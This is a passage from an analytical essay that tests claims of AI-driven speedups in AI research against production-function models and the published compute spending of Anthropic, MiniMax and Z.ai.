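Even these figures may be too low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that models improve both because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find algorithms that use compute more efficiently. AI labour speeds up only the algorithmic improvements. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the rate of algorithmic progress must more than double for the overall rate to double.

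In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two years of progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold improvement. If compute still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour at *a* = 0.5 and 39 times at *a* = 0.3. Cotra estimates that algorithmic research would have to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. After widening this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra arrives at 4 to 9 times the labour.

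That is enough only at the start, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose research gets harder at such a rate that staff and chips must together become twice as productive each year just to keep the old pace. A developer moving at double speed gets through two years of this difficulty in one. Its normal growth covers only half of that, so AI has to make up another factor of two. At *a* = 0.5, this means four times more labour on top of the original fourfold increase:

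```
start of the year:   4 times the labour
end of the year:     4 × 4 = 16 times the labour
```

The growth rate is invented, but at any rate above zero, a developer that holds its AI labour constant will see its speedup shrink. Sustaining a doubling for a year therefore takes more agents than reaching it. Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's labour uplift is now about tenfold, though it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

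Cotra finds that this matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly twelvefold uplift with internal models. The policy's example, in which algorithms and computing each contribute half of normal progress, allows a closer comparison. At *a* = 0.5, the fourfold output from the March poll would double the algorithmic pace and raise the overall pace to 1.5 times normal. A twelvefold uplift would make algorithmic research 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. METR's 1.9 falls between the two overall figures. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because both uplifts are self-reports of the kind METR distrusts and the match depends on the value of *a*.

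Cotra's tenfold uplift is also a speedup, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. If each doubling of the number of parallel agents added 50% to their effective labour, matching this speedup would take 51 workers in place of one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speedup by hiring any number of people.

### When chips for experiments run short

In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough extra labour can produce any pace of research, however scarce the chips. This is hard to believe of a field that depends on experiments, because a million researchers sharing one chip would spend nearly all their time waiting to use it.

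Economists capture this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At one, the function is Cobb–Douglas. Above one, they replace each other easily. A CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution) allows any of these values. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, and both set to 1 at the start, it is:

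```
pace = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r),   where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

elasticity 0.5:   r = −1,   so pace = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)
```

The last line is easy to understand if half of research time is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, one after the other. Extra labour shortens only the thinking. With compute held at 1, four times the labour gives a pace of 1.6, ten times gives 1.82 and a hundred times gives 1.98. No finite number of agents can double the pace, because it reaches 2 only with infinite labour, when thinking takes no time and the experiments take as long as before.

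A speedup of 1.9, METR's central estimate, would take 19 times the labour in this model, compared with 3.6 times under Cobb–Douglas. The upper end of METR's interval is above the model's ceiling, so no amount of labour would reach it. The next table shows how quickly the ceiling rises with the elasticity. Its last column covers a tripled pace, which algorithmic research would need in the policy's example.

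| Elasticity | Highest possible pace | Labour to double the pace | Labour to triple the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 0.9 | 512 | 4.2 times | 10.5 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | No limit | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2.6 | No limit | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |

The labour needed to double the pace depends heavily on the elasticity when it is below 0.7, but very little when it is 0.7 or more. It also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4, and tripling the labour would be enough to double the pace.

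The ceiling applies only while experiment compute stays at its baseline. If a developer doubles its labour and its experiment compute together, the pace doubles at every elasticity in the table. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but we can't tell from that how many chips Anthropic's researchers had for experiments. A developer could give its researchers more chips for experiments without making its final training runs larger.

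### Can labour replace experiments?

Economists usually estimate an elasticity of substitution from how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will shift its budget heavily towards compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied this method in 2025 to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and their result depended on how they measured research compute. When they measured it as a plain quantity, the elasticity was about 2.6, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. When they measured it by how many experiments near the scale of the largest current models it could run, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra labour alone would add nothing.

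The answers differ because the largest models grew along with companies' stocks of chips. A company with a thousand times as much compute can run a thousand times as many experiments of a fixed size, but if its main model also takes a thousand times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-scale tests than before.

Which measure is right depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. They often are, or developers wouldn't run them. But in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, a method that worked very well on small models brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The true elasticity probably lies between the two measures, but that range includes both values at which a doubling takes little AI labour and values at which it is impossible. Four companies also provide little data for an estimate. Their choices reflected chip shortages and fundraising as well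 as prices, and none of them had ever had ten times its usual labour per chip.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson, is a set of interviews with AI researchers connected with the research organisation Forethought. The interviews support the idea that plentiful labour could reduce the compute that research needs. Researchers with more time could check code for bugs before an expensive run, test ideas at a smaller scale first, and stop failing experiments early. The same number of chips would then support more useful experiments, so the effective supply of experiment compute would grow along with the labour.

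These savings are real but limited. Once every run is free of bugs, further checking saves nothing. The interviewees were also imagining careful assistants, and current agents are not always careful. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, both models wasted chip time on near-duplicate runs.

The case for large speedups often starts from a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as a normal one, but far fewer researchers and only a week instead of a year to use it. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress. If so, Greenblatt and Lifland argue, labour and time matter a great deal even when compute is fixed, and a company with far more and far faster researchers than today's should make correspondingly more progress.

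The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second doesn't follow from it. Under the CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, AI can never more than double the pace. A company with a fiftieth of the normal labour would progress about 25 times more slowly, as the thought experiment suggests, but one with fifty times the normal labour would progress only 1.96 times as fast. So someone can agree about the slow company and still think that extra researchers would achieve little.

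A defender could reply that it would be a coincidence if today's companies had exactly the number of researchers beyond which more stop helping. It would be less of a coincidence than it seems, because managers choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, and they have no reason to hire people who would only wait for experiments. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

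*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. If computing and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, an overall pace of 1.9 requires an algorithmic pace of 2.8, which is above the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights. If METR is right about the pace and about AI's large share of it, then either labour can replace experiments at Anthropic more easily than that elasticity implies, or Anthropic's researchers had more chips for experiments than the old trend would have given them. Anthropic has the records to check the second possibility and could settle it by publishing a single number.

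### The agent-hours behind a doubling

If an agent does as much work in an hour as a human, multiplying the extra worker-equivalents by eight gives the agent-hours needed per researcher-day. The table shows the results for several of the cases above, with costs for a hypothetical research staff of 1,000 people working 250 days a year. The lower price is the *TraceLab* average of $14.50 per agent-hour, and the higher price is about $150, based on the log-normal estimate of OpenAI's spending.

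| What the doubling takes | Agent-hours per researcher-day | Yearly cost at $14.50 | Yearly cost at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the labour, from agents 12 times as fast as people | 2 | $7 million | $75 million |
| 4 times the labour | 24 | $87 million | $0.9 billion |
| 10 times the labour | 72 | $260 million | $2.7 billion |
| 39 times the labour | 304 | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights, no extra experiment compute | No number is enough | – | – |

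A reasonable central range is 24 to 72 agent-hours per researcher-day, which corresponds to values of *a* between 0.5 and 0.3. The range would double if researchers threw away half of the agents' work. The top of the range is also uncertain because the labour needed for a doubling grows without limit as the elasticity falls towards 0.5, and the evidence doesn't rule out elasticities that low. An outsider who calculates that a claim needs 300 agent-hours per researcher, and finds that the developer can supply only 100, has therefore shown only that the claim fails under one production function. A refutation would have to use the requirement in the first row, two agent-hours a day for each researcher, which almost any company that trains its own models can supply.

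The chips for the agents are a small obstacle even in the fourth row. Spread over 24 hours, 304 agent-hours for each of 1,000 researchers means about 12,700 agents running at once. Li and Bye's estimate for leading models implies one to five agents per GB300 chip, so these agents would need about 2,500 to 12,700 chips. Experiment compute could easily cost more. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the cheapest way to double the pace is to buy more of both, and most of the spending may then be on chips for experiments.

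## Anthropic's accounts and the Colossus 1 lease as evidence

Doubling the pace of research at Anthropic would plausibly take 24 to 72 agent-hours per researcher-day. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts to prepare for selling shares to the public, so outsiders can now compare that requirement with the company's computing spending and purchase contracts. There is also some evidence about electricity. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the Colossus AI data centres, and its share prospectus gives the rent that Anthropic pays there.

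### The computing bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investor research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, puts that quarter's expense at $9.863 billion. At that rate Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

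Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that the expense rose 64% from the first quarter to the second, which is enough to split the first-half total:

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | 72 cents |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48 cents |
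| Third | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 58 cents |

The 77% rise in Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter probably overstates the growth in chips. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for computing rented under short-term commitments. The amendment, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't say how much more. If short-term computing cost twice as much, and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter, its capacity grew by only about 32%.

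Anthropic's compute expense will become harder to interpret because the company is changing how it obtains chips. Until recently, it mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accounting rules treat such leases more like investments, with the cost spread over time. Two companies running identical chips could therefore report different compute expenses for the same quarter.

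### How much of the bill is research

The compute expense covers more than serving customers, and Sacra warns that dividing it into revenue doesn't give a profit margin on Anthropic's products. Sacra's breakdown has no separate line for Anthropic's own use of Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing doesn't report how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers or what a token costs it, so an outsider can't use the filing to calculate internal use by subtracting customers' use from the total. Anthropic tracks the split internally. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measurements meant for the public.

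The accounts do allow a minimum estimate of research computing. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. That figure and the compute expense add up to more than Anthropic's total operating expenses, so they must overlap:

```
total operating expenses  = $16.286 billion revenue + $0.693 billion loss = $16.98 billion
everything except compute = $16.98 billion − $8.945 billion               = $8.03 billion
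compute within R&D        ≥ $9.74 billion − $8.03 billion                 = $1.7 billion
```

The true figure must be higher than the minimum, which assumes that every dollar Anthropic didn't spend on computing went to research, including the salaries of its salespeople and lawyers. The top of the range assumed earlier for OpenAI was 70% of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. If Anthropic kept the same share, serving customers cost $4.9 billion and left $4.1 billion for everything else.

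Because at least $1.7 billion went to research, serving customers cost at most $7.2 billion, or 44% of revenue. Anthropic's average cost of producing a token is therefore probably less than half of what it charges, which matters when estimating the cost of internal use from API prices. But this average covers subscriptions as well as API sales, so it may not hold for any particular model.

Research computing in this sense includes training runs and experiments as well as agents. It may exclude some internal inference, such as an accountant's or a salesperson's use of Claude.

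### What 2,000 heavy users would cost

Anthropic's agent use would cost $1.9 billion over 250 working days at API prices, or roughly 5% of its annualised compute spending, if its technical staff use agents as heavily as the log-normal estimate suggests OpenAI's researchers do, at a mean of about $3,800 each per day. This assumes 2,000 technical staff, which is a guess. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 each per month. The agents would add about $79,000 per person per month at API prices.

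The next table shows the yearly bill for different values of both guesses, and the bill's share of $39.5 billion, four times the third-quarter expense. The lowest price is the smallest mean consistent with OpenAI's two published percentiles, and the highest allows for much heavier use or more expensive models.

| Technical staff | $940 a day | $3,800 a day | $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.24 billion (0.6%) | $0.95 billion (2.4%) | $2.5 billion (6%) |
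| 2,000 | $0.47 billion (1.2%) | $1.9 billion (5%) | $5.0 billion (13%) |
| 5,000 | $1.2 billion (3%) | $4.8 billion (12%) | $12.5 billion (32%) |

Anthropic could afford every case in the table, and producing the tokens would cost it less than these API prices. A stricter test counts only the research computing that Anthropic must have had, which was at least $1.7 billion in the first half, or $3.4 billion a year. If tokens cost 30% to 44% of the API price to produce, the $1.9 billion bill falls to between $0.57 billion and $0.84 billion, which is a noticeable but still possible 17% to 25% of that annual minimum.

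The labour estimates for a doubled pace are also compatible with the accounts. For 2,000 people, 24 to 72 agent-hours a day each would cost $1.8 to $5.4 billion a year at $150 per agent-hour, or 5% to 14% of annualised spending. The most demanding finite case in the earlier table, 304 agent-hours a day, would cost $23 billion at the same price. Anthropic would struggle to spend that much while also serving customers and training models, but at the *TraceLab* price of $14.50 the same hours would cost only $2.2 billion. The accounts therefore can't rule out the claimed doubling under any production function that allows one.

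### Claims the accounts could refute

To use up $39.5 billion of computing a year, 2,000 people would each have to use $79,000 of it per working day, measured at Anthropic's own cost. If producing tokens costs 30% of their API price, that equals $263,000 a day at API prices, about 70 times the assumed mean of $3,800. At the *TraceLab* average of 73 cents per million tokens, $263,000 buys about 360 billion tokens. A company that claimed higher usage than this would need either more chips than Anthropic pays for or much cheaper tokens.

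Claims about the number of agents are harder to refute than claims about tokens. If Anthropic said each of its 2,000 technical staff had 1,000 agents running around the clock on working days, it would be claiming 12 billion agent-hours a year. At 30% of the *TraceLab* price, those hours would cost $52 billion, more than Anthropic spends on all computing, so the claim would look false.

But one of Anthropic's projects shows that agents can be far cheaper than that. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets, according to Sacra. If all the agents ran throughout, each used only about 10,500 tokens an hour, less than a sixth of what a *TraceLab* agent wrote. Even if all 210 million were output tokens, at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1, they would have cost $10,500, or 53 cents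 per agent-hour, before any charge for input. At that price, the imaginary 12 billion agent-hours would cost $6.3 billion and the claim would pass.

The accounts are a stricter test of claims about earlier years, when Anthropic had far less compute. In 2023, the same 2,000 people using agents at the same rate would have needed $570 million of compute even at 30% of the API price, more than the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute that year. Any claim about a past speedup has to be consistent with compute spending at the time, so a claim about early 2026 should be compared with the first quarter's annual rate of about $13.6 billion, not the third quarter's $39.5 billion.

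### Commitments for the next two decades

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its spending. The November amendment puts purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to incur around $448 billion of this before the end of 2030. Sacra gives the timing in more detail:

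| Period | Commitments falling due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

Less than 8% of the $895 billion total falls due in the first year. The total covers payments after 30 September, so none of it adds to the chips that Anthropic's agents had in, say, June 2026. The average over the 19 years it covers, about $47 billion a year, is far from the amount due in almost any individual year, though it happens to be close to Anthropic's current spending.

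The contracts also differ in start date and length. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes $417 billion of deals that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, along with $125 to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. A one-year contract would buy far more chips this year than a 20-year contract for the same total. Some amounts are ceilings, such as the "up to" $120.5 billion of computing that Anthropic can access through 2029 under its deals with SpaceX.

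Totals also depend on what an analyst includes. Forlini counted $542 to $567 billion in the October filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted about $800 billion in the same filing, including about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom. A week later, the amendment brought the published figure to $895.4 billion and raised the commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

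Even after a contract begins, its chips may not have arrived. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are full. They note that the filing omits how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

The $69.8 billion due in the next year is still useful for testing forecasts. It is 77% more than annualised third-quarter spending, and each dollar should buy more computing because long-term capacity is cheaper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with Anthropic Direct, infrastructure dedicated to its own use. But the commitments aren't an upper limit on supply, because Anthropic can sign more contracts, as it did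 between the two filings.

### The price of Colossus

Susan Hill reports that page 13 of SpaceX's prospectus gives Anthropic's payment as $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. anintent.pages.dev, relaying a CNBC report about the same prospectus, describes the payment as being for Colossus 1 alone and running through May 2029. The difference matters because the usual size figures, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts, are for Colossus 1. If the payment covers only that site, the arithmetic is:

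```
price per chip-hour = $1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 chips × 730 hours a month) = about $7.80
power per chip      = 300 megawatts ÷ 220,000 chips                       = about 1.4 kilowatts
```

$7.80 is far above the $2 to $3 assumed earlier for renting an AI chip. The rent is also high relative to the power supply. At $15 billion a year for 0.3 gigawatts, Anthropic would be paying $50 billion per gigawatt-year, while OpenAI paid roughly $14 billion in 2025, judging by its computing budget and average power.

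Anthropic pays extra for computing at short notice, but more than three times OpenAI's price would be a steep premium, so Hill's version seems more likely. At OpenAI's rate, $1.25 billion a month would pay for about 1.1 gigawatts, or some 800,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, at about $2.10 per chip-hour. The true price could be anywhere between $2.10 and $7.80, depending on how much of Colossus 2 the payment includes. An outsider who used $7.80 without checking which buildings the payment covered could underestimate the number of chips Anthropic has at SpaceX by a factor of nearly four.

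The power figure helps identify the site's chips. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts, or 1.4 kilowatts if doubled for overheads, as Epoch AI does. The newer GB300 needs more, at about 940 watts before overheads. If both size figures are accurate, Colossus 1 probably consists largely of older chips, which run fewer agents than newer ones.

### Agents and megawatts

If Anthropic's 2,000 technical staff used agents for as many hours as OpenAI's researchers, about 2,070 agents would be running at an average moment. The number of chips they need depends mostly on how the older chips compare with a GB300, which can run one to five agents on a leading model by Li and Bye's estimate. An H100 has about 40% of a GB300's peak arithmetic speed. On the Artificial Analysis test, however, the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, ran only one forty-first as many agents. Applying both ratios to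 Colossus 1 gives:

| Agents per chip compared with a GB300 | Agents the whole site could run | Power for 2,070 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 40% as many | 88,000 to 440,000 | 1.4 to 7 megawatts |
| One forty-first as many | 5,400 to 27,000 | 23 to 116 megawatts |

The second row is probably too pessimistic. It implies that one agent needs 8 to 41 chips, which would cost $17 to $87 an hour even at $2.10 per chip-hour. The *TraceLab* developers paid an average of $14.50 an hour at API prices, so Anthropic would lose money on customers like them. Anthropic also doesn't have to run its agents on older chips. Forlini describes a software layer that assigns Anthropic's work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds, partly to keep costs down.

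Spending provides another estimate of the power, with no assumption about agents per chip. At $3,800 each, 2,000 people would use $7.6 million of inference on a working day at API prices. Assuming that production costs 30% to 50% of that, the range used for OpenAI, it comes to $2.3 to $3.8 million:

```
at $7.80 per chip-hour:  12,000–20,000 chips, or 17–28 megawatts
at $2.10 per chip-hour:  45,000–75,000 chips, or 62–103 megawatts
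```

Cheaper chips raise the estimate because the same money buys more of them. The dollar-based estimates are far above the first row of the table, for the same reasons that OpenAI's dollar-based and agent-hour-based estimates differ.

Even 103 megawatts would be a small part of Anthropic's total. From the company's announced deals, 22V Research (2026) estimated that it had about 2 gigawatts of computing at the start of 2026 and would have over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The research agents would use a third of Colossus 1, but at most about 5% of the total at the start of 2026. An outsider trying to refute the claimed speedup would need to compare the agents' use with the whole fleet, because comparing it with one site isn't generous enough to the claim.

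### Estimating power from outside

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power without its owner's help. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the site's cooling must remove. Analysts can count the cooling units in satellite images, identify their size and work out the most heat they could remove. Permits for substations, gas turbines and backup generators provide separate limits on the site's power, and comparing images over time shows when a new building's equipment went in.

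These methods measure the most power a site could draw, which may be well above its actual use. Operators install spare cooling and generators in case some fail, and they often finish a building before all its chips arrive. Cooling also uses more power in hot weather, leaving less for computing within the same grid connection. An estimate from a single image can therefore be too high even if the analyst has identified every machine correctly.

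Converting power into chips adds more error. For 300 megawatts of H100s, Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 2 gives about 214,000 chips. The multiplier of 2.5 it uses for one recent type of server would give 171,000, a fifth fewer. Even for OpenAI, which disclosed its own power, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of H100-equivalents ran from 28% below the central estimate to 26% above it.

Estimates built from contracts can be further off. 22V Research warns that the timing in its estimate could be imprecise. If Anthropic had 2 gigawatts in use in the first quarter, its compute expense was about $7 billion per gigawatt-year, half of what OpenAI paid in 2025. Anthropic may have had better prices, or much of the 2 gigawatts may not have been running yet. A twofold error wouldn't change the result of this check, because the agents need such a small share of the total.

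### What the chips were doing

Even with Anthropic's exact compute bill and exact power readings from every data centre, an outsider could not check the claim that agents do much of its research. A research agent can run on the same chips, with the same model and software, as a customer's coding agent. A server also draws about as much power handling a request from an Anthropic engineer as it does handling a similar request from a bank.

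A detailed power meter could distinguish some kinds of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference for many separate users draws power more steadily. But a meter that identified every training run would still not separate internal inference from customer inference, and small experiments might look like either.

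Anthropic's spending on compute is less informative than its measured usage in one respect, because Anthropic pays for reserved chips even when they are idle. A rise in spending could come from more research agents, more customers, a larger training run or capacity that arrived before it was needed. In the third quarter, higher prices also contributed. Anthropic can also move work between clouds and types of chip, so the fact that it rents a particular building doesn't show what it will use that building for in the long term.

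Cryptography can't yet separate customer use from internal use either. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's internal numbers. The proof doesn't show whether a customer or a researcher made the request. To learn that, an outsider needs Anthropic's records of who sent each request and a way to check that the records are complete.

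## MiniMax and Z.ai: the check applied to small research budgets

Anthropic spends so much on computing for each member of its technical staff that it could afford almost any plausible amount of agent use. Smaller developers could afford much less. MiniMax, which makes language, video and speech models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM language models, are Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish enough detail for an outsider to separate research computing from customer computing, and both say their own models now do part of their research.

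### How three developers spent their research compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared MiniMax and Z.ai with OpenAI and estimated how much of each company's research compute spending went to final training runs, which produced the released models.

| Developer | Period stated | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
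|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released. They could have spent at most that amount on research agents, since the other spending went to training the models they released.

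The shares are much less certain than the totals. Denain and Wu estimated the arithmetic needed to train each model, converted it into hours on Nvidia's H800 chip and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. Most of the uncertainty for MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

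There is also a problem with the periods. The draft prospectus of MiniMax puts its cloud bill for training and experiments at $140.6 million for calendar 2024, which matches the $141 million. The bill for the period that Denain and Wu state was higher:

```
October–December 2024       = $140.6 million − $103.1 million = $37.5 million
October 2024–September 2025 = $37.5 million + $142.4 million  = $180 million
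```

The 22.6% share for final training was probably calculated from the larger total of $180 million. Hailuo 02 is estimated at $18 million and about 40% of MiniMax's final training, which implies about $45 million of final training. That is 25% of $180 million but 32% of $141 million, so the larger total fits better. If the 22.6% does refer to $180 million, MiniMax had about $139 million for everything other than final training.

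Z.ai's total looks too low as well. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of the $216 million total for the six months before. The total may be another calendar 2024 figure. It also leaves out the hardware Z.ai owns, whereas MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to use as training data. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowing from the leaders can't replace a company's own experiments. But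 borrowing can still help a follower improve its models quickly with little AI labour of its own, so the same claimed speedup in pace implies less inference for MiniMax than for OpenAI.

### What the two companies have claimed

When MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it wrote that the model could handle "30%-50% of the workflow" in an example from its reinforcement learning team. In that example, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs and fixes the code, while people step in for critical decisions. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) limits the figure to "certain research and development scenarios".

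Even if it were, it would take little inference. If M2.7 does 30% of the work, it adds the labour of 0.43 researchers for each human researcher, and at 50% it adds the labour of one. If agents work at human speed, that means 3.4 to 8 agent-hours per researcher per day. For 200 researchers over 250 days, the bill would be $2.5 to $5.8 million at the *TraceLab* average of $14.50 per agent-hour, or $26 to $60 million at the $150 estimated for OpenAI. MiniMax could have paid any of these sums from its 2024 research compute budget, so its claim passes the check.

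MiniMax also reported that M2.7 spent over 100 rounds improving the software around a model, with no human help, and raised its score on internal tests by 30%. In another test, M2.7 entered 22 machine learning competitions, each small enough for a single older Nvidia chip, in three 24-hour trials. Even if every competition had its own chip throughout, the trials would have used only 1,584 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost less than $5,000, not counting the model's own tokens. A small company can easily afford demonstrations like these, but they don't show how much its researchers use agents from day to day.

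Z.ai's claims are broader but less precise. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, the company said it encouraged all employees to hand most standardised work to its AutoClaw agent. In August 2026, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Z.ai described code generation, defect fixing and test writing as "largely completed autonomously by AI". It also said that an agent running GLM-5.3 had helped engineers write operators, the low-level routines that run a model on a chip, and halved the time this took. Z.ai added that "a large number of engineers" were still involved.

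Neither company has published the tokens, agent-hours or dollars behind these claims, so a stricter test has to be hypothetical. The test here is whether the two companies could use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do.

### Two hundred researchers at different prices

The table is for a company with 200 researchers who work 250 days a year. The figure of 200 is a guess at the size of MiniMax's research staff, about a third of its 568 full-time employees in June 2026. The first row uses OpenAI's median spending per researcher, and the second uses the log-normal estimate of the mean, both at API prices. The third row keeps the second row's token use but assumes that the company runs its own model at a tenth of the price.

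| Inference per researcher per day | Yearly bill | Share of MiniMax's $141 million | Share of Z.ai's $216 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $30 million | 21% | 14% |
| $3,800 | $190 million | 135% | 88% |
| $380 (same tokens, a tenth of the price) | $19 million | 13% | 9% |

At $3,800 a day, MiniMax would fail the check because the agents would cost more than all its research computing. Z.ai could barely cover the cost, and the $26 million it had left would roughly pay for its final training runs, with nothing for experiments. At a tenth of the price, both companies would pass easily. The researchers, agents and number of tokens are the same in both cases, so only the price changes the result.

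A much smaller discount would be enough. MiniMax's $141 million is $2,820 per researcher per day, so MiniMax would pass the check with any discount of more than 26%. If it could produce tokens for 30% to 50% of OpenAI's API price, the range used earlier for OpenAI's own costs, the bill would be $57 million to $95 million.

A tenth is realistic, though. Z.ai sells GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth of the price of the earlier GLM-5.2 and reports that the new model performs better. SemiAnalysis's cost of 5.6 to 11 cents per million tokens for GLM 5.3 is 8% to 15% of the 73 cents that the *TraceLab* developers paid, although the two figures may count cached tokens differently. Most of this saving comes from using a cheaper model rather than avoiding a markup. Z.ai's gross margin on its API business was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, so serving its customers cost about three quarters of what they paid.

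A cheaper model may need more attempts to do the same work, but it would have to use more than seven times as many tokens to raise the bill from $19 million to above MiniMax's $141 million.

MiniMax also has less reason than OpenAI to buy expensive tokens. At $3,800 a day, a researcher's agents would cost $950,000 a year. MiniMax's average employee cost about $240,000 a year in the first half of 2026, including share awards, so the company could hire almost four more people for the same money.

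### The verdict on later accounts

M2.7 came out in March 2026, so an outsider should compare MiniMax's claim with its 2026 budget. Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* puts MiniMax's R&D spending for 2025 at $253 million. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $296.9 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. MiniMax attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. The last two rows below are based on the assumption that compute was still about four fifths of R&D spending, as it was in the first nine months of 2025.

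| Period | MiniMax's research compute | $190 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $141 million | 135% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | $180 million | 106% |
| 2025 | About $200 million | 95% |
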